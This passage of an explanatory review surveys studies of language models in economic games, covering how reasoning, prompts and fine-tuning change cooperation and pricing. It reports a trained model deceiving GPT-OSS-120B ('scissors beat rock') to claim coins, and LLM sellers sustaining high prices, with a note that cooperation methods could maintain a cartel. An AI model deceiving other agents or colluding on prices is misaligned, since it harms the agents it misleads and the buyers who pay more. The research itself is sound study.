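The order of the options is another possible problem, because option A was always the cooperative one in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. If a model that answers immediately tends to pick the first option, reasoning could lower its cooperation just by reducing that tendency. In Bin Tareaf's *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), swapping the order of the two actions in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma reduced cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B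 and by 40 points in Llama 3.1. Li and Shirado acknowledge that future studies should randomise the order. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) did so and also found differences between developers.

The order of options cannot explain the smaller dictator gifts, because the models gave a number in that game instead of choosing from a list. Bin Tareaf also found a drop in cooperation like GPT-4o's when only the instructions changed. Qwen3-8B cooperated in every round of the repeated dilemma by default, and an instruction to reason step by step reduced its cooperation by 99 percentage points.

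Comparisons between models from different developers are much weaker evidence. *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* tests Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B in a game where contributions earn nothing until they pass a threshold. Qwen drifted towards free-riding, while Llama's groups reached the threshold. The paper attributes this to Qwen's stronger reasoning and Llama's altruistic intuition. But different companies trained the two models on different data, and many other differences between them could explain the result.

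### Mixed groups

Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds of the public goods game in groups of four. They tried every mix, from four copies of GPT-4o to four copies of o1, and ran each 100 times. The models were given everyone's choices and earnings from earlier rounds, but not the number of rounds left.

Groups of only GPT-4o gained 3,932 points on average, and groups of only o1 gained 740. These figures appear to exclude the points the players received each round, because ten rounds of full cooperation would add 4,000. The o1 groups cooperated about 20% of the time throughout, and the more copies of o1 a group contained, the less it earned.

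In mixed groups, o1 tended to earn more than GPT-4o by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions, at least in the early rounds. But GPT-4o contributed less over time, which left o1 with less to exploit. In groups with two copies of each model, cooperation began at 57.5% and ended below 50%, even though o1 cooperated somewhat more over time. A model can therefore earn more than its partners in every group it joins and still earn less than it would in a group of cooperators.

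At first, o1 had no information that the game would continue, so it had no clear reason to build a reputation. This experiment therefore does not show that o1 was bad at repeated games in general. Li and Shirado also note that o1's choices varied with the stakes and with what others did, so it was not an unconditional defector.

### When models can reward and punish

*Corrupted by Reasoning*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), describes a longer game, based on Gürerk and colleagues' experiment with people. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every copy chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other after seeing everyone's contributions and a group without rewards or punishments.

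Each player then received 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and the researchers multiplied each group's pot by 1.6 and shared it equally. Players received 20 more tokens, which members of the sanctioning group could spend on punishments and rewards. Each token spent on punishment took three tokens from another player, and each token spent on a reward gave another player one. If nobody punished, each player earned 52 tokens a round when everyone contributed everything and 40 when nobody contributed.

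| | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the sanctioning group | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 43.7 |
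| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 47.6% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 39.8 |

The people in the original experiment contributed 18.3 tokens. The four models without special training in reasoning, shown in the top rows, all contributed more than the reasoning models. o1-mini's contributions collapsed over the 15 rounds, while o3-mini's stayed near a fixed amount at low or medium effort. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the rules and the wording for Llama 3.3 70B and o1-mini, the contrast between the two models largely remained.

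More reasoning did not always mean lower contributions. OpenAI's o3-mini, which has an adjustable reasoning-effort setting, contributed more at higher settings, although the highest figure comes from a single run. At high effort it earned about 36.9 tokens per player, less than the 40 each would have earned if every player had free-ridden. Contributions of 12.6 should have earned each player about 47.5 tokens. Rewards only move tokens between players, so punishments must have destroyed the other 10.6.

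The experiment also doesn't compare models with and without reasoning, because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked every model to explain its choices and told it to "reason deeply" when choosing a group. GPT-4o contributed more than two thirds of its tokens under these instructions, whereas in Li and Shirado's experiment reasoning in written steps cut its cooperation to about a third. The chance of rewards or punishment may explain the difference, since even a selfish player can gain by contributing if others reward it or punish those who hold back. In a group of seven, a player who gives nothing keeps about 15 more tokens than one who gives everything, but loses 18 if each of the other six spends one token on punishment.

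Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the models' explanations into 15 types. They grouped the models by how their contributions changed over time, then compared those that became more cooperative with o1-mini, the only model whose cooperation collapsed. Explanations from the cooperative models were 63 percentage points more likely to include the argument that a choice would encourage cooperation. Explanations from o1-mini were 32 points more likely to include an appeal to a Nash equilibrium and 28 points more likely to include an appeal to free-riding. In one, o1-mini wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff".

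These differences do not prove that game-theoretic thinking caused the defection, because a model may write an explanation to fit a choice it would have made anyway. Some models may also cooperate because they misunderstand the payoffs, as some people do. Llama 3.3 70B wrote that contributing everything would increase the project's earnings and therefore its own. But in a group of seven, each token it contributed returned only 0.23 tokens to it, so contributing would lower its earnings unless other players responded with rewards or larger contributions. Reasoning could reduce cooperation by correcting this mistake.

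### Sharing a resource that can run out

Reasoning models have done better in GovSim, a simulation in which several agents share a resource, such as a fishery, and can negotiate how much each will take. If they take too much, they destroy their own future income. The original paper, *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), reports that only the largest and most powerful models ever used the resource sustainably, and that even the best survived in fewer than 54% of runs.

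Van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, largely reproduced those results and also tested newer models, including DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model derived from it. Models trained for reasoning outperformed general-purpose models of similar size. Silverio et al. (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, likewise found that a 14-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 could sustain the resource, although smaller models had failed in the original study.

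This is the opposite of what Li and Shirado found, but the game is also different. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), a group passes the test if the fishery lasts 12 months, and groups usually fail because they take more than 70% of the fish in the first harvest. A selfish agent that plans ahead therefore has good reason to limit its catch. DeepSeek-V3 passed this test, though it defected in 97 of Li and Shirado's 100 prisoner's dilemmas.

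Some of the failures may come from poor arithmetic. Prompting agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they do can improve results, but Silverio et al. found that most of the improvement came from the numbers in the prompt, not the moral principle. An agent that can work out a safe catch itself needs less of this help, which could explain why training in reasoning was useful.

### What models remember

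Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, varied how many past rounds of a repeated game language models could see, from 0 to 80. Seven models each played against copies of themselves for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of another round each time. The researchers told the models this probability and asked them to aim for long-term reward. They then compared models that wrote out their reasoning with models that gave only a decision.

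The table shows average earnings per round, with early rounds weighted more heavily. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection earned 100 and mutual cooperation 200. In the trust game, earnings ranged from about 4 without cooperation to about 10 with full cooperation.

| Without → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma, no past rounds visible | Trust game, 80 past rounds visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 200 → 100 | 4.1 → 6.3 |
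| GPT-OSS-20B | 178 → 122 | 7.4 → 4.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 188 → 119 | 4.4 → 6.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 200 → 114 | 10.0 → 5.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 200 → 130 | 5.4 → 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 200 → 167 | 7.8 → 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 200 → 111 | 10.0 → 10.0 |

When Liu and colleagues showed the models no past rounds, all seven earned less in the prisoner's dilemma if they reasoned. Players who remember nothing cannot reward cooperation or retaliate against defection, so each round is effectively a one-shot game. When the reasoning models could see one past round, all seven cooperated at least 99% of the time. A self-interested player who understood repeated games could play this way. But the models that didn't reason cooperated almost as reliably with one visible round, so reasoning was not necessary for this cooperation.

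Cooperation declined in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game when models could see more past rounds, and reasoning usually made the decline steeper. In the most striking case, Llama 3.3 70B, shown 80 past rounds of the trust game, always cooperated without reasoning but cooperated only 6.9% of the time with it. This is a worst case, because Liu and colleagues picked out the game with the largest gap for each model. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated fully in the other three games while reasoning, and Gemma 3 12B and GPT-OSS-120B earned more in the trust game when they reasoned.

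A long record gives a reasoning model more past defections to reason about. Cooperation recovered substantially when Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented cooperative ones, so the length of the record was not the main problem.

They also fine-tuned Mistral 7B on examples of reasoning about the long-term consequences of actions in a public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game, and from 35% to 100% in the trust game, which it had not been trained on. This suggests that cooperation depends on what a model reasons about as well as whether it reasons. But 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so Mistral may have learned mainly to cooperate rather than to plan.

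### Do models recognise textbook games?

The training data of language models includes many accounts of the prisoner's dilemma. A model that defects after reasoning might therefore be repeating the textbook argument instead of reasoning from the payoffs. Cooperation might also be a response to the positive associations of the word "cooperate". Researchers can check by changing the wording or the payoffs.

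In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four models from 2024 play 50-round games against copies of themselves. The table shows how often the models cooperated when they answered without reasoning first.

| | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named prisoner's dilemma | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2% |
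| Neutral description, same action names | 100% | 100% | 100% | 51% |
| Actions renamed Circle and Square | 52% | 36% | 47% | 72% |
| Six unnamed dilemmas with random payoffs | 7–39% | 4–11% | 0–1% | 0–95% |

All four models' choices depended on more than the payoffs. The three larger models always cooperated when the actions were called Cooperate and Defect, whether or not the prompt named the game. Renaming the actions cut their cooperation by about half or more, and most of the rest disappeared when the payoffs were random. The smallest model almost always defected in the named game but cooperated about half the time when the same payoffs were described neutrally.

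Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found signs of the same reaction inside the models. In Llama 3 8B, the later stages of processing shifted sharply towards cooperation when the actions had their usual names, but not when they were called Circle and Square. Adjusting one pattern of activity in the model could raise its probability of cooperating from zero to 93%.

When the three larger models reasoned step by step in the game that used the word "Cooperate", their cooperation fell from 100% to roughly 0%, 22% and 15%. Some of that fall may have come from reasoning overriding a reflex to choose that word, since changing the word also lowered cooperation when the models answered directly. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested the Circle and Square version only with direct answers, so their results don't show how much reasoning would lower cooperation without the word.

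Li and Shirado's results are harder to explain by the names of the actions. The researchers labeled the choices Option A and Option B and never named the games, yet GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas. But they described Option A as giving points to a partner or contributing to a group project, and that wording may also have encouraged cooperation.

Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs in the ultimatum game so that a familiar answer became wrong. A responder who rejected an offer got 40 points instead of nothing, so a self-interested player should reject any offer below 40. He tested 12 models with offers from 10 to 50 points.

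Only a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1, the only one of the 12 with special training in reasoning, set its threshold correctly. It rejected offers of 10 to 37 points more than 95% of the time and accepted offers of 40 or more. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, much as people tend to reject less than about a third. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when it could have had 40.

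In this test, the reasoning model seems to have responded to the payoffs rather than repeated a learned answer. This evidence comes from only one model, and Bin Tareaf completed fewer runs with it than with the others. The model also cooperated in 73% of rounds in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so responding to payoffs did not make it always defect. Some other models behaved more as if they were repeating a learned answer. Of the ten he could check, three defected in the last round of a repeated game even when they had nothing to gain by it.

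## Language models taught game theory or trained on payoffs

Researchers have taught language models about games by putting a lesson in the prompt or by training the models further. The first method resembles experiments in which randomly chosen students were given a page about self-interest to read. A lesson affects the model only while it is in the prompt, whereas the effects of training carry over to every later conversation.

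### Strategic lessons in the prompt

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had groups made up of Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 play a ten-round public goods game with punishment. In every round, each model received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.6 and split it equally among the four models. The models could then punish each other, and each token spent on punishment took three tokens from the model being punished.

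Some groups played this game straight away, while others first played up to three short games: a two-player prisoner's dilemma, a four-player version of it and a public goods game without punishment. After each short game, another model, Claude Opus 4.1, wrote a strategic lesson of two or three sentences from a summary of the results. Madmoun and Lahlou added these lessons to the prompts for later games. In another test, they replaced the lessons with neutral advice, such as to consider the options carefully.

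| Before the final game | Average payoff per model (tokens) |
|---|---|
| No games or lessons | 211.7 |
| One short public goods game, strategic lesson | 199.0 |
| All the games in random order, strategic lessons | 182.0 |
| All the games from simple to complex, strategic lessons | 153.6 |
| The same games from simple to complex, neutral lessons | 251.1 |

The full sequence of games cut payoffs by 27.4% with strategic lessons but did not cut them with neutral lessons. This suggests that the content of the lessons caused the drop, rather than the experience of playing the games. The models did not change between games, and the prompts seem to have carried over only the lessons, so the earlier games probably could not have affected the last one in any other way.

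The loss could be much smaller or larger than 27.4%, because earnings also varied among the comparison groups. Groups given neutral advice earned 39 tokens more than groups given no lessons, even though the advice contained little useful information. In a separate experiment, groups without lessons averaged only 184.4 tokens in what appears to be the same game. Groups given the full set of strategic lessons still earned less than any of these.

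Some of the lessons were also bad advice. In one trial, the models cooperated at first in the four-player dilemma and then all defected in the third and last round. Claude concluded that "preemptive defection from round 1 is the dominant strategy". Defecting from the start is not a dominant strategy in a repeated game, because it earns less against partners who would otherwise have cooperated for a while, although backward induction leads selfish players to do it. In the two-player version, two players who cooperate twice and then defect get 7 points each, while two who always defect get 3 each.

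One DeepSeek agent cited the lesson from the four-player dilemma when it decided to defect in the first round of the final game, even though that game was longer and allowed punishment. Madmoun and Lahlou found this kind of "learned pessimism" in 62% of the written reasoning they examined from groups with strategic lessons, and in less than 5% from groups with neutral ones. They acknowledge that lessons written by people, or a sequence that began with games that reward cooperation, might have worked better.

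### Lower payoffs and lower cooperation

Payoffs in this game depend on punishment as well as contributions. Over the ten rounds, each model would keep 200 tokens if nobody contributed or punished, and would earn 320 if everyone contributed everything and nobody punished. Low contributions alone could not have pushed the average down to 153.6, so punishment must have reduced it by at least 46 tokens.

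The lessons therefore did not make the models play as game theory predicts selfish players would. Selfish players would reason backwards from the tenth and last round, so they would not contribute or pay to punish anyone, and each would have earned 200 tokens.

Cooperation probably fell too, since Madmoun and Lahlou report that contributions declined fastest after the full set of strategic lessons. But they also list a cooperation rate of 0.0% for both the strategic and the neutral lessons, and they don't define the measure. It cannot mean that nobody contributed, because the models with neutral lessons must have contributed at least 8.5 of their 20 tokens per round on average to earn 251.1 tokens.

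In another of their experiments, greater cooperation came with lower payoffs. When the models could each send a one-word message before contributing, contributions rose from 48% to 71%, but the average payoff fell from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens. These figures imply that punishment reduced the average payoff by about 73 tokens without messages and 158 with them.

### Training a model to be selfish

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 400 worked examples of how a purely self-interested player would act in a prisoner's dilemma. They fine-tuned another copy on 400 examples for a player who also follows a moral rule inspired by the philosopher Immanuel Kant.

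In their version of the dilemma, one player moves first and the other sees that move before replying. The table shows how often each model cooperated, averaged over six sets of payoffs. The figures for people come from an earlier experiment with 112 participants.

| | Moving first | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 31% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 98% | 2% |
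| GPT-4o told to be self-interested | 66% | 100% | 34% |
| GPT-4o trained on self-interest | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o trained on the partly Kantian rule | 98% | 89% | 6% |

Telling GPT-4o to be self-interested worked badly. It still always cooperated with a partner who had cooperated, and it became more willing to cooperate with one who had defected, which a self-interested player would never do. Training on self-interest removed both kinds of cooperation. The fall from 98% to 0% cannot be explained by an expectation that the partner would defect, because the model already knew the partner's move. The comparison may understate what prompting can do, because Lu and colleagues limited GPT-4o's answers to 20 characters, which left no room for written reasoning. In other experiments, reasoning alone made GPT-4o defect much more often.

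But the trained model did not always act selfishly. It always cooperated when it moved first, even when its own stated predictions implied that defecting would earn more points. With one set of payoffs, it predicted that about half of partners would cooperate whatever it did, so cooperating would earn about 28 points on average and defecting about 50. Lu and colleagues suspect that too many training examples were cases where cooperating first earned more points.

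It also did poorly in an ultimatum game, which was not part of its training. It rejected every offer of 15 points, though rejecting left it with only 10. OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini came closer to textbook self-interest without this training. They cooperated at most 4% of the time in the dilemma, whatever the payoffs, and accepted every offer in the ultimatum game.

### A partly Kantian player

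Kant held that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull turned a version of this idea into a formula, which Lu and colleagues used for their second model. In its simplest form, a player values an action at

(1 − *κ*) × own payoff, given what the other player does + *κ* × own payoff if the other player acted the same way

The weight *κ* (kappa) is 0 for a purely self-interested player, and a higher *κ* gives the moral question more influence. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, as before, and the other player is going to cooperate. Cooperating is then worth 3 whatever *κ* is, because both parts of the formula give 3. Defecting earns 5, but would earn 1 if both players did it, so it is worth

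5(1 − *κ*) + *κ* = 5 − 4*κ*

Cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4*κ*, which means that *κ* must be at least 0.5.

If the other player is going to defect, cooperating is worth 3*κ* and defecting is worth 1, so *κ* needs to be only one third for her to cooperate. She gives up 1 point by cooperating with a defector, compared with 2 by cooperating with a cooperator. A player whose *κ* is 0.5 or more therefore cooperates whatever she expects of others. A lecturer could not make her defect by convincing her that most people are selfish, though this could work on the player with social preferences described earlier.

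Lu and colleagues set *κ* at 0.5 and applied the formula to whole strategies, which specify a first move, a reply to cooperation and a reply to defection. This makes the player less forgiving. If everyone starts by cooperating and reciprocates cooperation, nobody has to reply to a defection, so the moral part of the formula doesn't affect that reply. The player then chooses it out of self-interest and defects. The trained model mostly followed this pattern, cooperating with 89% of cooperators and 6% of defectors.

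With one of the six sets of payoffs, the Kantian rule calls for different behavior than simple kindness. Mutual cooperation earned each player 45 points, while a player who defected on a cooperator got 90 and left the other with 10. If everyone cooperated when moving first but exploited cooperators when moving second, each player would average 50 points over the two roles, more than from mutual cooperation. The Kantian model repaid cooperation 32% of the time with these payoffs, compared with 90% for the original GPT-4o. It always repaid cooperation with the other five sets, where mutual cooperation earned more than taking turns at exploitation.

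### When sellers cooperate

Lu and colleagues also tested the models as sellers. Two copies of the same model sold competing products and set their prices in each of 300 rounds. Each unit cost 1 to produce. If each seller maximised its own profit in a single round, given the other's price, both would charge about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.93.

The two sellers face a social dilemma. Each can gain by undercutting the other, but both earn less if both do it. Keeping prices high is therefore cooperation between the sellers, and it makes their customers pay more.

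The table shows average prices in the last 20 rounds. One prompt stressed long-run profit, and the other pointed out that undercutting a rival increases sales.

| | Prompt stresses long-run profit | Prompt mentions undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| GPT-4o trained on self-interest | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| GPT-4o trained on the partly Kantian rule | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The self-interested model colluded less than the original GPT-4o. Under the first prompt, GPT-4o's price was 81% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, while the self-interested model's was 56%. Under the experiment's demand formula, about 79 of every 100 potential customers would buy at GPT-4o's price, 86 at the self-interested model's price and 94 at the competitive price. Training that makes agents less cooperative with one another can therefore benefit buyers when the agents would otherwise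 cooperate to keep prices high.

The Kantian model's low prices are harder to explain. The formula counts only the seller's own payoff, not buyers' interests. A seller who picks the price that would earn her the most if her rival charged the same will charge the monopoly price. With *κ* at 0.5, she should charge more than the competitive price even in a single round, but under the second prompt the model charged slightly below it.

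Lu and colleagues interpret this as a preference for outcomes that everyone could adopt. But "everyone" would have to include buyers, whom the formula leaves out. The training examples may have taught the model a broader idea of moral behaviour than the formula contains. The result could also be partly due to chance, because the researchers ran each pair of sellers only three times under each prompt.

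### Training on economics problems

Whereas Lu and colleagues trained models to pursue a particular aim, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Like an Economist*, trained one to solve economics problems, which is closer to what students do in a course. They started with a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output). They fine-tuned it on 868 worked solutions and then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour. In this stage, the model attempted 1,800 problems and they rewarded correct answers.

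The trained model, called Recon, answered 186 of 300 new problems correctly, up from 145 before training. Zhou and colleagues then had it play against itself 20 times in each of ten games it had not trained on. The share of plays that ended in a Nash equilibrium rose from 59% to 69%.

The increase in equilibrium play is weak evidence about cooperation. One of the ten games was the prisoner's dilemma, whose only equilibrium is mutual defection, and the model reached that outcome in 19 of 20 games before training and in all 20 afterwards. In a game between two competing sellers, who usually face a similar dilemma, equilibrium play fell from 3 games to 2. Most of the increase came from games such as "Wait-Go", where equilibrium play rose from 5 games to 13.

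Zhou and colleagues also counted wins against GPT-4o-mini. The model they trained won every prisoner's dilemma both before and after training. A player can outscore a partner in this game only by defecting while the partner cooperates, so counting wins rewards exploitation. A model that always cooperated with a cooperative partner would score well but never win.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that training on economics problems could help align AI agents, or make them act as people want. But in the prisoner's dilemma, both players would be better off if they left the equilibrium together, so equilibrium play is not a reliable sign of alignment.

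The training could still have taught the model something useful about cooperation. Of the 1,800 problems, 650 were about repeated games, including 250 on how the threat of punishment can sustain cooperation. The original model answered 84% of questions about dominated strategies correctly but only 22% of those about punishment strategies such as grim trigger, so it was better at the reasoning for defecting in a one-shot game than at the reasoning for cooperating in a repeated one. Zhou and colleagues did not report how often Recon cooperates in a repeated dilemma, so measuring that would be a natural next test.

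### Learning from payoffs alone

A model can also learn to defect without lessons or economics problems. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Each model played against itself, and each side's reward was its own payoff.

One of the games was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Piche and colleagues did not name the game and called the actions A and B, so the models could not rely on familiar words. At first, all the models earned more than they would have by always defecting, but with training they moved towards always defecting. The announced length of the game probably does not explain this, since Piche and colleagues found no difference when they trained models on games of random length.

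Standard reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if it earned more than usual, and treats the other player as a fixed part of the environment. Defecting earns more than cooperating against a partner who does not reliably retaliate, so both copies learn to defect, and each earns 1 point per round instead of the 3 it would earn if both cooperated.

One remedy is to reward each player for the total payoff of both. Piche and colleagues tried this in a game they call Trust-and-Split. Two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each player has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages, and then each claims some of the coins. If their claims total more than ten, the coins are divided in proportion to the claims.

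Two honest players who always let the player with the winning hand take all the coins earn a total of 100 points per round, an average of 50 each. If both claim all the coins, they get five each, which are worth 50 points to one player and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5.

| Training method | Points per round with a copy of itself | Points per round against a greedy model | Greedy model's points |
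|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for own payoff (the greedy model) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Reward for total payoff | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Models that learned to maximise the players' total payoff did almost as well as possible when they played each other. But when they played a greedy model, it earned almost three times as much as they did, because they kept giving up coins and it gave none back.

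### Taking the other player's learning into account

The last row of the table shows a method called Advantage Alignment, which takes into account that the other player is learning too. Like standard reinforcement learning, it gives each action a score and makes actions with positive scores more likely. The score starts with the player's advantage, which is how much more the player earned from that round onwards than in comparable games. Advantage Alignment then adds a second term:

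score = own advantage + *βγ* × partner's advantage × weighted sum of own earlier advantages

The number *β* sets the weight of the second term, and *γ* gives less weight to older rounds. If a player's recent rounds have gone well, the weighted sum is positive and adds a bonus to actions that help the partner; if they have gone badly, the sum is negative and the bonus becomes a penalty.

For example, an action might give a player 1 point less than usual and her partner 3 points more. Standard reinforcement learning gives this action a score of −1 and makes it less likely. Piche and colleagues set *β* at 0.5 and *γ* at 0.9 for the prisoner's dilemma. If the player got 2 points more than usual in her only earlier round, the second term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 × (0.9 × 2), or about 2.4. The score becomes 1.4, and she learns to help. If she got 2 points less than usual in that round, the score is −3.4,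 and she learns not to help. A partner who is also learning then gets more points by treating her well.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained Qwen model played something close to tit for tat. It cooperated with copies of itself and with unconditional cooperators, and it lost out to a constant defector only in the first round. When Piche and colleagues removed the second term, the average payoff between copies fell from 2.96 points per round to 1.

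They then trained new models to earn as much as possible against a fixed opponent in Trust-and-Split. The new models learned to cooperate with the Advantage Alignment model, because no other strategy earned more. But they learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running at low reasoning effort. One claimed the coins by telling GPT-OSS-120B that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this.

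Advantage Alignment does not make a model generous to everyone. In Trust-and-Split, a model trained this way earned 44.9 points per round against the models trained to maximise the total, which earned 37.1. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) uses a method from the same family to exploit other players in some games and to reach outcomes that benefit both players in others.

The method is also unreliable so far. Two of the eight training runs in Trust-and-Split ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down and produced malformed output. The method also requires both players' rewards during training. These are easy to get for a developer who trains both players, but may be impossible to get when the other agent belongs to a competitor. Simply telling a model to play tit for tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma, but not in the two more complicated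 games.

Piche and colleagues did not test the method on competing sellers. Among sellers, rewarding cooperation could mean matching a rival's high price, and punishing defection could mean starting a price war whenever the rival cuts its price. An agent that is good at sustaining cooperation could therefore also be good at maintaining a cartel.

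## Surveys of cooperation across many language models

In the paired tests described earlier, written reasoning often made a model cooperate less in one-shot games. Surveys from 2026 compared many models and found no simple tendency for better reasoners to cooperate less. Better reasoners should show that tendency if reasoning ability in general leads to defection.

### Cooperation rates of 25 models

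The largest survey is *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, from April 2026. Felipe Affonso had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games. Ten of these tested cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt included the number of rounds.

Average cooperation across all ten cooperation games ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures are not specific to the prisoner's dilemma, though the paper sometimes presents them that way. The table shows the models from the three developers with the most entries.

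| | Cheaper models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5: 39.8% | Sonnet 4.5: 69.0%, Opus 4.5: 70.4%, Sonnet 4.6: 70.9%, Opus 4.6: 71.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini: 50.3%, GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5%, GPT-4.1 Nano: 15.1%, GPT-5 Mini: 6.3%, GPT-5 Nano: 1.5% | GPT-4.1: 53.7%, GPT-5.3: 23.0%, GPT-5.4: 48.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 8.3%, 2.5 Flash: 28.5%, 3 Flash: 56.8% | Gemini 3 Pro: 56.2%, 3.1 Pro: 35.7% |

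Affonso concludes that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability does. The evidence for this is mixed. In the published rates, the developer accounts for about 40% of the variation between the 25 models, but seven random groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average. The pattern comes mainly from Anthropic's four larger models, which had the four highest cooperation rates. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate was unremarkable among the cheaper models.

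The two columns are also not quite comparable. The cheaper models played each other as well as fixed strategies such as tit for tat, while the larger ones played only fixed strategies, and played each combination once. Opponents had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6 and 50% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5. If Haiku had faced the same mix of cooperation and defection as Opus and responded as it usually did, the gap between their cooperation rates would have shrunk by nearly half. But Haiku's own defections partly caused the difference in opponents' behavior, since many fixed strategies retaliate. More cooperative opponents would hardly have changed the result for GPT-5 Nano, which cooperated only 2.1% of the time even after its opponent had cooperated.

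Cooperation fell with each generation of OpenAI's cheaper models and rose with each generation of Google's cheaper models. But GPT-5.4 cooperated almost as often as GPT-4o Mini, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated much less than Gemini 3 Pro, so neither trend holds across all of a developer's models.

### With and without thinking

Three pairs in the survey test the effect of reasoning more directly. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without extended thinking and 39.3% with it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without it and 26.5% with it. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated slightly more often (36.6%) than DeepSeek-V3 (31.0%). These differences are much smaller than the fall to zero that Li and Shirado found in Qwen3-30B.

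One likely reason is that these games were repeated, so careful reasoning did not always favour defection. Another is that models without extended thinking also wrote text while deciding what to do, so the survey compared more reasoning with less reasoning rather than with immediate answers. The survey also lists GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano as models without thinking, although OpenAI designed both to reason before they answer.

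Comparing many models has the same weakness as comparing economics students with other students, because the groups can differ in several ways at once. Between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, OpenAI may have changed the training data, the model's size, the behaviour it rewarded and the safety training, and any of these could have lowered cooperation. Models from one developer also share much of their training, so 25 models provide less evidence than 25 independent cases would. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's method of training models on written principles may explain its models' high cooperation, but acknowledges that the data cannot identify the cause. To identify it, researchers would need copies of one model that differ in only one stage of training.

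### What models do in the last round

Affonso also identified three patterns in how cooperation changed over ten rounds.

| Cooperation rate | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro behaved much like a self-interested player who builds a reputation and then exploits it. GPT-5 Nano defected in almost every round, which is consistent with backward induction, but it may have treated each round as a one-shot game. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated more than half the time when nobody could retaliate. Affonso interprets this as a sign that the model values cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that it may just not apply backward induction to these choices.

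These patterns do not vary consistently by developer. GPT-4.1 fell from 47.1% in round nine to 1.5% in round ten, much like the Gemini 3 models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 60.9% to 32.2%.

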